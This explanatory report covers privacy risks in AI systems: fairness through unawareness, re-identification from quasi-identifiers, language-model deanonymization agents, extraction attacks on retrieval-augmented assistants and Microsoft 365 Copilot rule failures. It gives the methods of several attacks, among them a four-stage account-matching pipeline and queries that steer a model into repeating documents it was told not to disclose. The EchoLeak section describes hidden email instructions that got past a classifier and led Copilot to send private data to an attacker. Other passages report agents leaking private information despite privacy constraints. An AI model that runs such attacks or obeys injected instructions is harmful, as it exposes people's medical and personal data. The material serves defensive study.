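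The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other groups. Without race, the model could not fully account for that difference, and it missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than among White patients. Adding race reduced those misses but caused more false alarms in the same groups. Khor and colleagues favour including race, partly because a missed recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

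The evidence is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. The gap in false alarms between the best and worst groups grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points, while the gap in misses shrank only from 8.9 to 7.6. On a measure that weighs both kinds of error, the model without race performed slightly better for White and Black patients, and the model with race performed slightly better for Hispanic and Asian patients. The samples are also small. The 8.3% miss rate for Black patients has a confidence interval of 2.1% to 15.5%.

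An attribute can also help a model interpret other data. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compared a bowel cancer screening algorithm that ignored race with one in which a family history of the disease could count differently for Black participants. The paper argues that such adjustments can compensate for differences in data quality, whereas deleting race would leave those differences uncorrected.

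### Fairness through unawareness and the needs of auditors

Computer scientists call leaving out the sensitive attribute "fairness through unawareness". *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) defines a system as meeting this standard if it does not explicitly use the attribute to calculate a score or to set the cut-off for a decision.

The standard prevents open discrimination, and *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) calls it "extremely simple to guarantee". An auditor can check it by reading the list of inputs, without running the model or collecting data on the people it affects. The standard also makes deliberate discrimination less precise. If the lender knew each customer's religion, it could refuse every member of the minority and nobody else, but if it knew only the district, it would refuse 100 people outside the minority and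 accept 100 people in it. When the remaining data is only weakly related to the attribute, leaving the attribute out removes most of the information about it.

But any model that omits the attribute passes the standard, however strongly its other inputs correlate with that attribute. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that the standard therefore cannot detect discrimination through proxies. An auditor has to know who belongs to the minority to discover that the lender refuses 90% of them. Lotfinia and colleagues had six collections of chest X-rays, but only two recorded race, so they could not check the other four for racial gaps.

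Auditors sometimes guess the missing attribute instead. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be perfectly fair with respect to the guessed attribute but unfair with respect to the true one. Suppose an auditor treats everyone in Northside as a member of the minority and everyone in Southside as a non-member. The lender has a further proxy, such as purchases from religious shops, and uses it to refuse 100 of the 1,000 people in each district, all of them members. The auditor calculates a refusal rate of 10% in both districts and finds no discrimination, but the lender has refused 200 of the 1,000 members and none of the 1,000 non-members.

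Removing the proxies is another option, and cropping X-rays to the lungs shows that this can sometimes be done with little loss. It is harder when the proxy is also useful. A lender may need an address to estimate a house's value, and a doctor needs to know which drugs a patient takes.

For reasons like these, some researchers argue that organisations should collect protected attributes and use them appropriately, according to *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms* (2021). An organisation can keep the attribute out of the model and give it only to the people who test the results. Lotfinia and colleagues, for example, used race to compare error rates but not to classify the X-rays. But if a hospital responds to a racial gap by setting a different cut-off for each group, it has to know the patient's race whenever it uses the model, which unawareness forbids. Even a file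 that only auditors can open creates a new risk, because somebody could steal it or use it for another purpose.

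## Re-identifying people after names are removed

A system that infers Parkinson's disease from a prescription doesn't expose anyone until someone links the prescription to a person. Deleting names, addresses and identity numbers is meant to prevent this, but it often fails because the data still contains quasi-identifiers, which are details that can identify a person when combined.

### ZIP code, birth date and sex

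By 2000, most American states collected hospital records, and many passed them on to researchers and companies. The records often left out names and addresses but gave each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, showed how to attach names to diagnoses by matching these records with a voter list. The list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which Sweeney bought for $20, gave every voter's name and address along with the same three details. Using the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans were probably unique by ZIP code, birth date and sex.

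A rough calculation gives the same figure. Suppose a ZIP code has 8,000 residents, all under 80. There are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. If people are spread evenly across them, the chance that none of the other 7,999 residents shares a given person's combination is:

(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 0.87

*Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* (Cook, 2018) uses 9,330 people and 56,940 combinations, for which the same formula gives 85%.

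In reality, people are not spread evenly. Take two ZIP codes, one with 1,000 residents and one with 15,000. The average is still 8,000, but nearly everyone lives in the larger one, where the chance of being unique is only 77%. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's estimate and got 61% for 1990. Golle could not fully explain the difference but suspected that the 1990 census gave ages too coarsely for each ZIP code. With more detailed data from the 2000 census, Golle found that the share of unique people depends heavily on how precise the details are:

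| Known in addition to sex | With county | With ZIP code |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year only | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Birth year and month | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Full birth date | 14.8% | 63.3% |

The typical American under 50 was one of about 200 people with the same ZIP code, sex and birth year. If the day and month of birth are also known, the chance that none of the other 199 share them, leaving that person as the only match, is (364/365)^199 ≈ 58%.

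Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove the day and month of birth and at least the last two digits of the ZIP code, so it largely defeats this attack. A list of forbidden data can work well against quasi-identifiers that its writers already know about.

To name the person behind a unique record, an attacker also needs a second source that includes that person. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports a later test by Sweeney's team on volunteers who had shared their DNA with a research project. About 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team named 241 of them (42%) using voter lists and other public records, and the project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames.

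### Details that no list anticipates

The diagnoses, drugs and procedures that Safe Harbor leaves in a record can also single people out. In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated doctors describing a patient to a chatbot one detail at a time. After each detail, they counted how many people in a synthetic population of 133,262 still fitted the description. This count is called k, and a k of 1 means the patient is unique.

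The simulated doctors began with the patient's age to the nearest decade, sex and race, then moved on to conditions and medication. None of these details is on the Safe Harbor list. After the first detail, a typical patient was one of about 13,700 possible people. A median of seven details shrank that group to fewer than five people, or four details when the doctors gave the rarest ones first. By the end of the conversation, 80% of patients were in groups smaller than five, and 65% were unique.

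These figures apply to a population the size of a small city. An attacker who did not know where the patient lived would find many more matches, and would also need a database of everyone's conditions and medication, which an insurer may have but a stranger probably does not.

Data about behaviour can identify people without medical or demographic details. In 2008, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked some of the film ratings that Netflix had released without names for a competition to public profiles on IMDb, a film website. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) note in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that a handful of film preferences was enough. The attack scored the similarity between an anonymous set of ratings and each public one, and named the best match only if its score was high enough.

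Obscure films are the best evidence of a person's identity, because few people have rated them. When Lermen and colleagues adapted the attack, they gave each film a weight of 1/log(1 + c), where c is the number of people who rated it. A film with 10 ratings then counts nearly five times as much as one with 100,000. A rule against names, addresses and birth dates would not have removed any of the ratings.

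According to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), re-identification attacks used to require expert knowledge, custom software and a lot of manual work, which limited how many people would try them. They also worked best on data already in columns, so someone who wanted to match forum posts had to read them.

### Matching accounts with language models

Lermen and colleagues used language models to do that reading. Their attack has four stages:

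1. **Extract.** A model summarises what a person's posts reveal, such as a profession, a city or a hobby.
2. **Search.** The system converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest.
3. **Reason.** A more capable model compares the closest candidates with the target and picks one or none.
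4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match, so that an attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

In the main test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 active accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the correct matches because these people had posted links to their LinkedIn profiles. Before the test, a language model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. Recall here is the share of the 987 people the attack matched correctly, and precision is the share of its proposed matches that were correct.

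| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26% | 4% |
| All four stages | 54% | 45% |

A large part of the language models' advantage is that they could use anything in the posts, whereas the older method could use only 332 fixed attributes, such as employers and programming languages.

People who write more are also easier to re-identify. In a second test, the researchers matched Reddit users across film forums using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, the attack found 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

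People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, so they probably reveal more than someone who is. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate their recall. Their main test also guaranteed that every target had an account to find. In practice, most people an attacker looks for may have no account on the forum, and each of them is an opportunity for a false match. The researchers account for this with a formula:

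precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a matching account. Of those targets, the attack matches a share T correctly and a share W wrongly. Of the targets without a matching account, the attack proposes a match for a share F.

To estimate these rates, the researchers split people's Reddit histories into an earlier and a later half and tried to match the halves. They report that the attack would still have at least 9% recall at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. But with π = 0.0001 and T = 0.09, that precision requires F to be no more than about one in a million. The claim may be true, but the test cannot establish it because it included only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure so low a rate.

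In a simpler approach, the researchers gave an AI agent a description of a person and let it search the web. Of 338 Hacker News users, it named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 per person. It correctly named only nine of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice. Many of their posts were too general to distinguish them from other software engineers once the direct identifiers were gone.

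### Interviews with scientists

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI at work. An AI system had conducted the interviews, and Anthropic had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output. This description is a strong quasi-identifier if the scientist has published the work.

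A language model found that 24 of the scientists had mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that fitted each description, and Li compared the most promising ones with the transcripts by hand. Six matched closely in their methods, results, timing and teams. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

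The six are a quarter of the interviews Li attacked but 5% of the interviews with scientists. The share could rise as more of the scientists publish the projects they described. When Li reported the results, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the correct names, so later attacks on the same interviews had to confirm their matches in other ways. Lermen and colleagues' agent named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews. Their first attempt gave a confident answer for 124 of them, but in 60 cases the agent had only found Anthropic's published dataset. They repeated the promising searches and kept a name only if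 it came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 people, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repetition filters out random errors, but a wrong name can still pass if the agent makes the same mistake in each run.

### A test with known answers

To measure success properly, Wen and Li created 822 synthetic interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions about their lives, and had linked to their own websites. A language model wrote each interview using facts from those websites. The researchers then removed people's names, along with the names of companies the interviewees had founded and works they had created. They gave the interviews to 15 configurations of AI models, most of which could search the web but not see results from the forum.

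The five best configurations identified between 47% and 48% of the interviewees. The main difficulty was finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the agents identified the person 91% of the time. Three open models also identified 15% to 28% of interviewees using only what they had learned in training. Blocking web access therefore does not fully prevent re-identification, at least for people with a public profile.

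The agents' confidence ratings were a good guide to which answers were right. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names marked as high confidence. An attacker could therefore ignore most of the wrong names without checking any of them.

More than half of the interviewees were journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors or actors, who have far more written about them online than most people do. Wen and Li caution that their rates do not apply to the general population. When only confident answers are counted, the average configuration identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer and research topic point to one person, whereas a large cast shares a film credit. A harpsichord maker such as Ilona Varga is probably easier to find than a bus driver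 with the same disease.

### Clinical notes under Safe Harbor

Medical records are harder to test because researchers can rarely compare them with the open web. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed the Safe Harbor identifiers with Philter, a widely used scrubbing tool, then trained a small language model to predict six facts from the scrubbed text: the patient's sex, type of insurance, part of the city and whether their area was rich or poor, plus the year and month of the note. The model predicted the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time.

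The simulated attacker looked up every patient who fitted the predictions and picked one at random. The chance of success was therefore:

P = (chance that the right patient is in the group) × 1/(number of people in the group)

This was 0.34% at best. An attacker who always guessed the most common answers would have succeeded at most 0.009% of the time.

The attacker in this test had a complete database of the hospital's patients and labelled records for training the model, which few outsiders could obtain. But the attack used only six broad facts and ignored unusual details such as a harpsichord. A person who searched the web for those details might do much better at identifying some patients.

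The attack that Jiang and colleagues tested would identify at most about 5,760 people in a single database, however many patients the database held. The six facts have 5,760 possible combinations, and picking at random from the people who share a combination identifies about one of them on average. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to all urban Americans and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 people. To identify that many, an attacker would need separate patient databases from a great many hospitals.

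An earlier test found a much higher re-identification rate. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match notes about heart failure patients to a database of several thousand profiles. With almost nothing masked, it matched about 90% of the notes. After the best of three scrubbing tools had masked everything it detected, the model still matched 9%.

The researchers favoured the attacker by choosing notes that contained many of the details in the profiles, and by including addresses, birth dates and record numbers in those profiles. If the scrubbing tool missed any of these identifiers in a note, the model could have matched them to a profile. The 9% therefore includes both re-identification that resulted from failures to enforce the rule and re-identification that would have happened even if the rule had been enforced perfectly.

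Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) are more reassuring in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*. They cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data. Only one involved data that met a recognised standard such as HIPAA's, and it identified 0.013% of people. Ford and colleagues also know of no British patient harmed because of shared health data. One co-author works for a company that manages such data, and an attacker who identified a patient in secret would not publish the result. Still, the small number of known cases is some evidence that these attacks are uncommon.

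Ford and colleagues mainly argue that scrubbing should be one protection among several. In Britain, approved researchers generally read scrubbed notes inside a secure computer system that stops them from bringing in other data without permission. This prevents them from comparing the text with a second source, which every attack described here requires. Ford and colleagues estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the probabilities that the scrubber misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real, and that the attacker gains access. The product is close to zero, but the first two probabilities cover only missed identifiers, and an attacker can recognise a unique combination of facts even if the scrubber has missed nothing. The low estimate therefore depends on controlling access, and it would not apply to a copy of the notes that an assistant with web search could read.

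### Rewriting text to blur its details

If the facts in a text identify someone, a defender can change the text as well as mask the names. Wen and Li compared several ways of doing this on 143 of their synthetic interviews. They chose interviews that at least one model had already identified, so the rates are higher than in their main test. The table gives the average success rate across 12 model configurations.

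| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Interviewees identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Presidio masks names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62% |
| Presidio masks them and a model paraphrases the rest | 1.50% | 46% |
| A specially trained model finds identifying phrases, which are then paraphrased | 0.91% | 48% |
| The same model finds the phrases, which are then deleted | 2.64% | 35% |
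| A model replaces identifying facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34% |

Masking with Presidio did little to prevent re-identification, and the strongest model still identified 85% of the interviewees. Paraphrasing helped more, but rewording a description of an unusual career keeps the details that can identify someone.

Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks, including what the agents had searched for, to find the phrases that helped identify people. Deleting the phrases it marked cut the attacks' success rate by more than half. They have not yet tested the model on other kinds of people or against attackers it was not trained on.

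False details worked about as well and required fewer changes, but the model that inserted them had a list of known facts about each person, which an organisation would first have to compile. Some attackers also noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. When an attacker is misled by a false detail, it may name somebody else, who then has to deal with the consequences.

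Wen and Li also tried leaving the text unchanged and instructing the models not to identify anyone. Average success fell to 22%, the lowest of any condition. Two configurations stopped naming people correctly altogether, while Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people than before. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, the name had already appeared in its search results. The instruction also offers no protection against an attacker who runs an open model without it.

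*Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) addresses a narrower problem, in which someone finds the original of a scrubbed document by searching for a phrase from it. The method lists every phrase that occurs fewer than a set number of times in the collection, then has a language model reword those phrases until none of them points to a single document. The rewriting is meant to keep the content true, so it leaves in the facts that an agent could look up. Someone with all the originals could also still find the match with more sophisticated methods.

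The loss of usefulness is harder to measure than the gain in privacy. Wen and Li counted changed characters, but they point out that a short edit can remove the fact a reader needs. In Varga's note, with her name and diagnosis already gone, a rewriter could turn "harpsichord maker" into "craftworker", "born 1961" into "in her sixties" and "Vermont" into "New England". Many more people would fit the description, and an assistant could still learn from the note that levodopa may cause nausea. But a researcher studying whether workshop solvents contribute to Parkinson's disease would lose the most relevant detail. Inserting a false trade would be worse for that researcher, because the note would then count as evidence about the wrong occupation. Zhao and colleagues' rewritten patient records carried the same risk.

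An organisation can decide how much detail to blur by trying to re-identify people in its own text before releasing it. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a method for hospitals. A simulated attacker ranks the possible patients for each note, and a statistical method produces a shortlist that contains the right patient with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital redacts more or withholds the note. The paper cites guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner that uses a risk threshold of 0.09. A shortlist needs at least 12 names to meet that threshold if everyone on it is equally likely to be the patient. The result depends on the attacker and database that the hospital simulates, so a note that passes today could fail after Varga's workshop puts up a website.

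## Leaks through retrieval and connected data

A hospital could obscure every unusual detail in its training notes and still connect the trained assistant to the originals, as Ilona Varga's hospital did. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) would then add the original notes to the prompt, with those details intact.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tried to extract private emails and medical conversations from four language models. The attack recovered nothing when the models had no documents to search, but it recovered up to 49% of the medical collection when the researchers connected the documents.

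### How a question retrieves a document

Suppose a company connects an assistant to its staff email. The system works in five steps:

1. It splits long documents into passages.
2. It converts each passage into an embedding, which captures its meaning, and stores it in an index.
3. When somebody asks a question, it converts the question into an embedding too and finds the passages with the closest embeddings, typically between three and ten.
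4. It combines the developer's instructions, the passages and the question into one prompt.
5. The model processes the whole prompt and writes an answer.

One of the emails, invented here, is about a broken lift:

> The engineer is coming on Tuesday between 8 and 10. Rosalind Achterberg can't manage the stairs since her operation, so she'll work from home: 17 Tern Close, 01632 960417. If he's late, ring me on 07700 900582. Desmond

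An employee asks when the lift will be working again. The email is the closest match, and because the search selects passages rather than individual facts, the system fetches all of it. The prompt then contains a home address, two phone numbers and a colleague's medical news. The model may well answer only "Tuesday morning". But if the employee then asks whether the repair affects anyone, the model can mention Achterberg's operation, even though nobody has attacked the system or asked for private information.

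An exclusion rule could apply at four points:

| Where the rule applies | What the company could do | What the rule would miss here |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Scrub phone numbers and addresses before storing the email | The operation |
| Search | Search only the emails that the employee may open | Everything, if Desmond wrote to all staff |
| Retrieved passages | Mask personal details before the model receives them, perhaps depending on who is asking | Whatever the detector misses |
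| Answer | Block answers that contain phone numbers or addresses | An answer about the operation |

The company could leave the whole email out of the index, but then the assistant could not answer the question about the lift. The company would also have to leave out many other emails. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) extracted 168,202 different email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers from the 517,401 messages in the Enron collection.

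### Extraction experiments

Most experiments test a user who is deliberately trying to extract documents. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, distinguishes targeted attacks, which seek a particular document or type of data, from untargeted ones, which collect as much as possible. Some targeted attacks only test whether a document is in the collection. Even that can be harmful if, for example, the collection contains only the records of an addiction clinic's patients.

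He and colleagues tested an untargeted attack on 1,000 entries each from the Enron emails and HealthcareMagic, a collection of online conversations between patients and doctors. The simulated attacker could only ask questions, as any customer could. Each query steered the search towards entries the attacker did not yet have and instructed the model to repeat what it retrieved. The system fetched ten entries at a time, so 100 queries could in theory have covered each sample, and the researchers allowed about 300. They counted an entry as extracted if the copy was at least 90% accurate.

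The table gives the share of medical conversations extracted after the researchers had instructed the models not to disclose the documents.

| Model | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 49% |

The instruction completely stopped the earlier attacks on two of the models, but it had almost no effect on the new attack. A developer who tested it only against the earlier attacks would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

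The researchers also tried defences that change what the model receives. One was a similarity threshold, which stops the system from fetching passages that are not close enough to the question. Even when the threshold was strict enough to discard about half of the relevant documents, the attacker got 24.6% of the collection with the first 100 queries. Without a threshold, the attacker got 29% to 30% from three of the four models with the same number of queries. Another defence was to add public documents as decoys. When the researchers raised the number of Wikipedia passages from one for every five medical conversations to one for every conversation, the total extracted fell from 44.2% to 33.5%.

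Summarizing the documents before the model received them reduced word-for-word extraction to zero. However, the summaries kept most of the documents' meaning, and a judging model rated the resulting answers above ordinary ones only 20% of the time. A detector built to catch manipulative prompts missed the attacks on two of the models and flagged 96% of a set of complicated but harmless prompts.

These extraction rates depend on the size of the collection. With ten entries per query, 300 queries can return at most 3,000 entries, enough to cover a collection of 1,000 three times but only 1.5% of the roughly 200,000 conversations in the full HealthcareMagic set. An attacker facing a large collection would need far more queries, which gives the operator more chance to notice. The models are also old by late 2026 standards.

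Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, made their attack's queries more effective by using the answers received to estimate which topics the collection covers, then asking about those explored least. They tested the attack with 250 queries on each of three models and three collections: the Enron emails, HealthcareMagic and synthetic financial documents. When ChatGPT-4 answered questions about the Enron emails, 93% of the queries leaked at least one piece of personal data, for a total of 735 items. The best of five earlier attacks succeeded with 31% of its queries. On the financial documents, 99.5% of the new attack's queries leaked at least one item.

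The share of queries that leaked something is probably a safer guide than the totals. The system fetched three passages per query, so 250 queries could return at most 750, yet Lyu and colleagues count 1,492 leaked passages, including repeats. They also left out the built-in safety filters that a commercial product would probably have.

Unlike He and colleagues, they found that summarizing the documents gave little protection. The results may differ because the studies counted different things. He and colleagues looked for nearly exact copies of whole entries, which a summary prevents, but a summary can still contain a name or a phone number. Neither study tested scrubbing the documents before indexing them, the exclusion rule that most directly addresses this problem. Scrubbing would presumably have removed most of the phone numbers and email addresses but left most of the medical details.

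Some evidence comes from products in use. He and colleagues cite a study of 1,331 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose, often by uploading files. It found that 618 leaked a total of 3,645 files, including a bank's internal audit records. Some uploaders may not have considered their files secret, but that is unlikely for the audit records.

### Leaks over several turns

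A conversation gives an attacker more opportunities than a single question, because many assistants add the earlier messages to each new prompt. Khaderi and colleagues studied how this affects data that a model memorized in training. They connected three older open models whose training data included the Enron emails to a collection of Wikipedia passages with none of the Enron contact details. The researchers excluded details that were already in the prompt, so any real Enron address they counted had to come from the weights or a lucky guess.

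They ran ten-turn conversations, each beginning with the first words of a real Enron email. The table gives the average number of real contact details disclosed per conversation.

| Model | No retrieval, history cleared | No retrieval, history kept | Retrieval, history cleared | Retrieval, history kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.68 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
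| Pythia-12B | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

Retrieval made the models disclose less memorized data, as earlier researchers had found with single questions. Disclosures fell by 74% to 83% when the system cleared the conversation history after each turn, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the history. Keeping just the previous turn led to about as many disclosures as keeping the full history.

The content of the retrieved passages hardly mattered when the history was cleared. Random Wikipedia passages of the same length produced at least 91% of the reduction, so the extra text itself seems to draw the model away from what it memorized. A developer should not treat this side effect as a privacy control. The advantage also disappears if the retrieved documents themselves contain personal data.

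Between 29% and 53% of the real contact details in the answers from the study's main experiment were already in the prompt. An auditor who counted these as memorized would wrongly blame the training filter for details that the attacker had typed in. Auditors would also underestimate how much the model discloses in a conversation if they asked only single questions.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

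In early 2026, an exclusion rule failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which has 15 million paid seats. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives an account by an administrator at one of the affected organisations. The administrator had written a data loss prevention rule to stop Copilot from processing any email or document labelled "Confidential".

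An error in Microsoft's code let Copilot Chat summarize labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite a rule excluding them. Customers reported the error on 21 January. Microsoft issued a notice on 3 February and was still rolling out the fix a week later. One administrator learned of the error only from a reader's comment. The rule was correctly written and switched on, so checking its settings would not have revealed the failure.

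After the correction, the administrator sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The rule now kept the contents out of the reply, but the reply still confirmed that a confidential message about the project existed.

The known harm is small. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, according to DIGIT. England's National Health Service, whose IT support site had carried Microsoft's notice, told the BBC that the contents stayed with the people who wrote the emails and that no patient information had been exposed, TahawulTech reports. Both organisations have an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because drafts and sent emails are normally in the author's own mailbox. Copilot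 processed emails it was forbidden to process, but separate access permissions apparently still prevented it from revealing them to anyone else.

A rule can also cover less than its name suggests even when the software works as designed. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) describes a label setting that stops Copilot from using a file's contents in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook by blocking content analysis. According to Microsoft's documentation, the same content remains available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat. An administrator who tested the setting only in Word would think it worked everywhere.

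### EchoLeak and the risk from outside emails

Permissions limit which documents an assistant can fetch for a user, but they do not control where the information goes next. The security company Aim Labs demonstrated this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it reported to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and send private information from the same prompt to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

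Microsoft had safeguards against this kind of attack, but Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that it evaded a classifier meant to recognise malicious instructions and got around a control that removed suspicious links. Even with these safeguards, Copilot's design still allowed a stranger's email and the company's confidential files to end up in the same prompt. A permission check might have found nothing wrong, because the employee may have been allowed to open every file that Copilot used.

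Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, says such attacks need three things: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. Removing any one would stop the attack. An exclusion rule can reduce the access to private data. If the rule works, an attacker cannot use Copilot to steal the contents of labelled files, because those contents never enter the prompt. This is a good reason to use exclusion rules even in systems that already enforce permissions.

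In June 2026, the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) described another flaw like EchoLeak. The security company Varonis had discovered this one, which let attackers use specially written web links to steal emails and authentication codes. Microsoft has fixed it too.

Since August 2026, administrators have also been able to restrict the second ingredient. Microsoft offers a preview setting, off by default, that stops Copilot from drawing on emails from outside the organisation, according to Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, tested the setting and found that it took a long time to have any effect. During that delay, an administrator could wrongly believe that the protection was active.

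### Files that too many people can open

Permissions protect a document only if the company has set them correctly. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which Copilot is helping an employee plan her goals when it tells her, based on a restructuring file, she is about to lose her job. Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view, but many employees can open far more than anyone intended because of old group memberships, public links or sites shared with the whole company. Microsoft calls this one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

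Before assistants, an employee would have had to know that the restructuring file existed or spend hours looking for it. An assistant searches every file the employee can open. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen many cases in which AI agents gave employees important information that they should not have had. Zenity sells products to prevent this and the article gives no figures, so his claim does not establish how common the problem is.

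A label rule would have kept the restructuring file out of Copilot's answers only if somebody had labelled it. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a new control, expected in January 2027, that will let its Cowork assistant leave out files and emails that Microsoft's software has already classified as sensitive, even if they carry no label. Any errors in that classification will affect what the control excludes.

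### Memory, web search and tools

Some assistants save notes about a user's earlier conversations and add the relevant ones to later prompts. This memory works like another document collection, but users may not realise they are adding to it. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to help word a kind message to an employee who is starting chemotherapy. Six months later, the manager asks who should lead a project that involves a lot of travel. The company has excluded its personnel files, but the assistant may retrieve the note about chemotherapy and recommend someone other than that employee. It could do this without mentioning the illness, so a filter that checks the answer for health information would find nothing.

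Assistants can also combine sources that are harmless separately. The same manager's assistant might have access to a shared calendar, which shows that an employee is away every third Thursday, and to expense claims, which include parking on those days. A web search finds that the car park belongs to a cancer hospital. The company may have checked and approved each source separately, and none of them contains a diagnosis, but the assistant infers one by combining them. If it includes the employee's name in its web search, personal data also leaves the company.

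Since July 2026, files that Copilot creates have automatically received the strictest label in the data it used, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026). In Kusenberg's test, a report based on highly confidential material about an invented takeover was labelled "Highly Confidential". This keeps confidential material protected when Copilot rewrites it. It would not help the employee with cancer, because a new file takes its label from its sources, and neither the calendar nor the expense claims would have a strict label.

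Instructing an assistant to keep information private does not reliably prevent leaks. Khaderi and colleagues cite work by Juneja and others in which AI agents collaborating on a task disclosed private information they had received for it, despite privacy constraints. They also cite a study by Das and others in which defences protected private information from single questions but not from repeated questions over several turns.

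### Deletion and permissions for each user

If an assistant has to use sensitive records, retrieval gives the organisation more control than training the model on them. When Varga asks the hospital to delete her note, the hospital can remove it from the index, and later searches will not find it. If the note was in the training data, the hospital would have to retrain the model or rely on a blocklist like OpenAI's.

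A retrieval system can also give users different access, so that Dr Hale can search Varga's notes but the receptionist can't. Weights don't allow this, because everyone who uses the model shares the same ones. In the extraction experiments, attackers could recover other people's documents because the system searched one collection for everybody. If it had searched only the documents each user was allowed to open, an attacker with an ordinary account could have extracted only those. The high extraction rates are therefore most relevant to systems such as customer service chatbots, where strangers all query the same collection.

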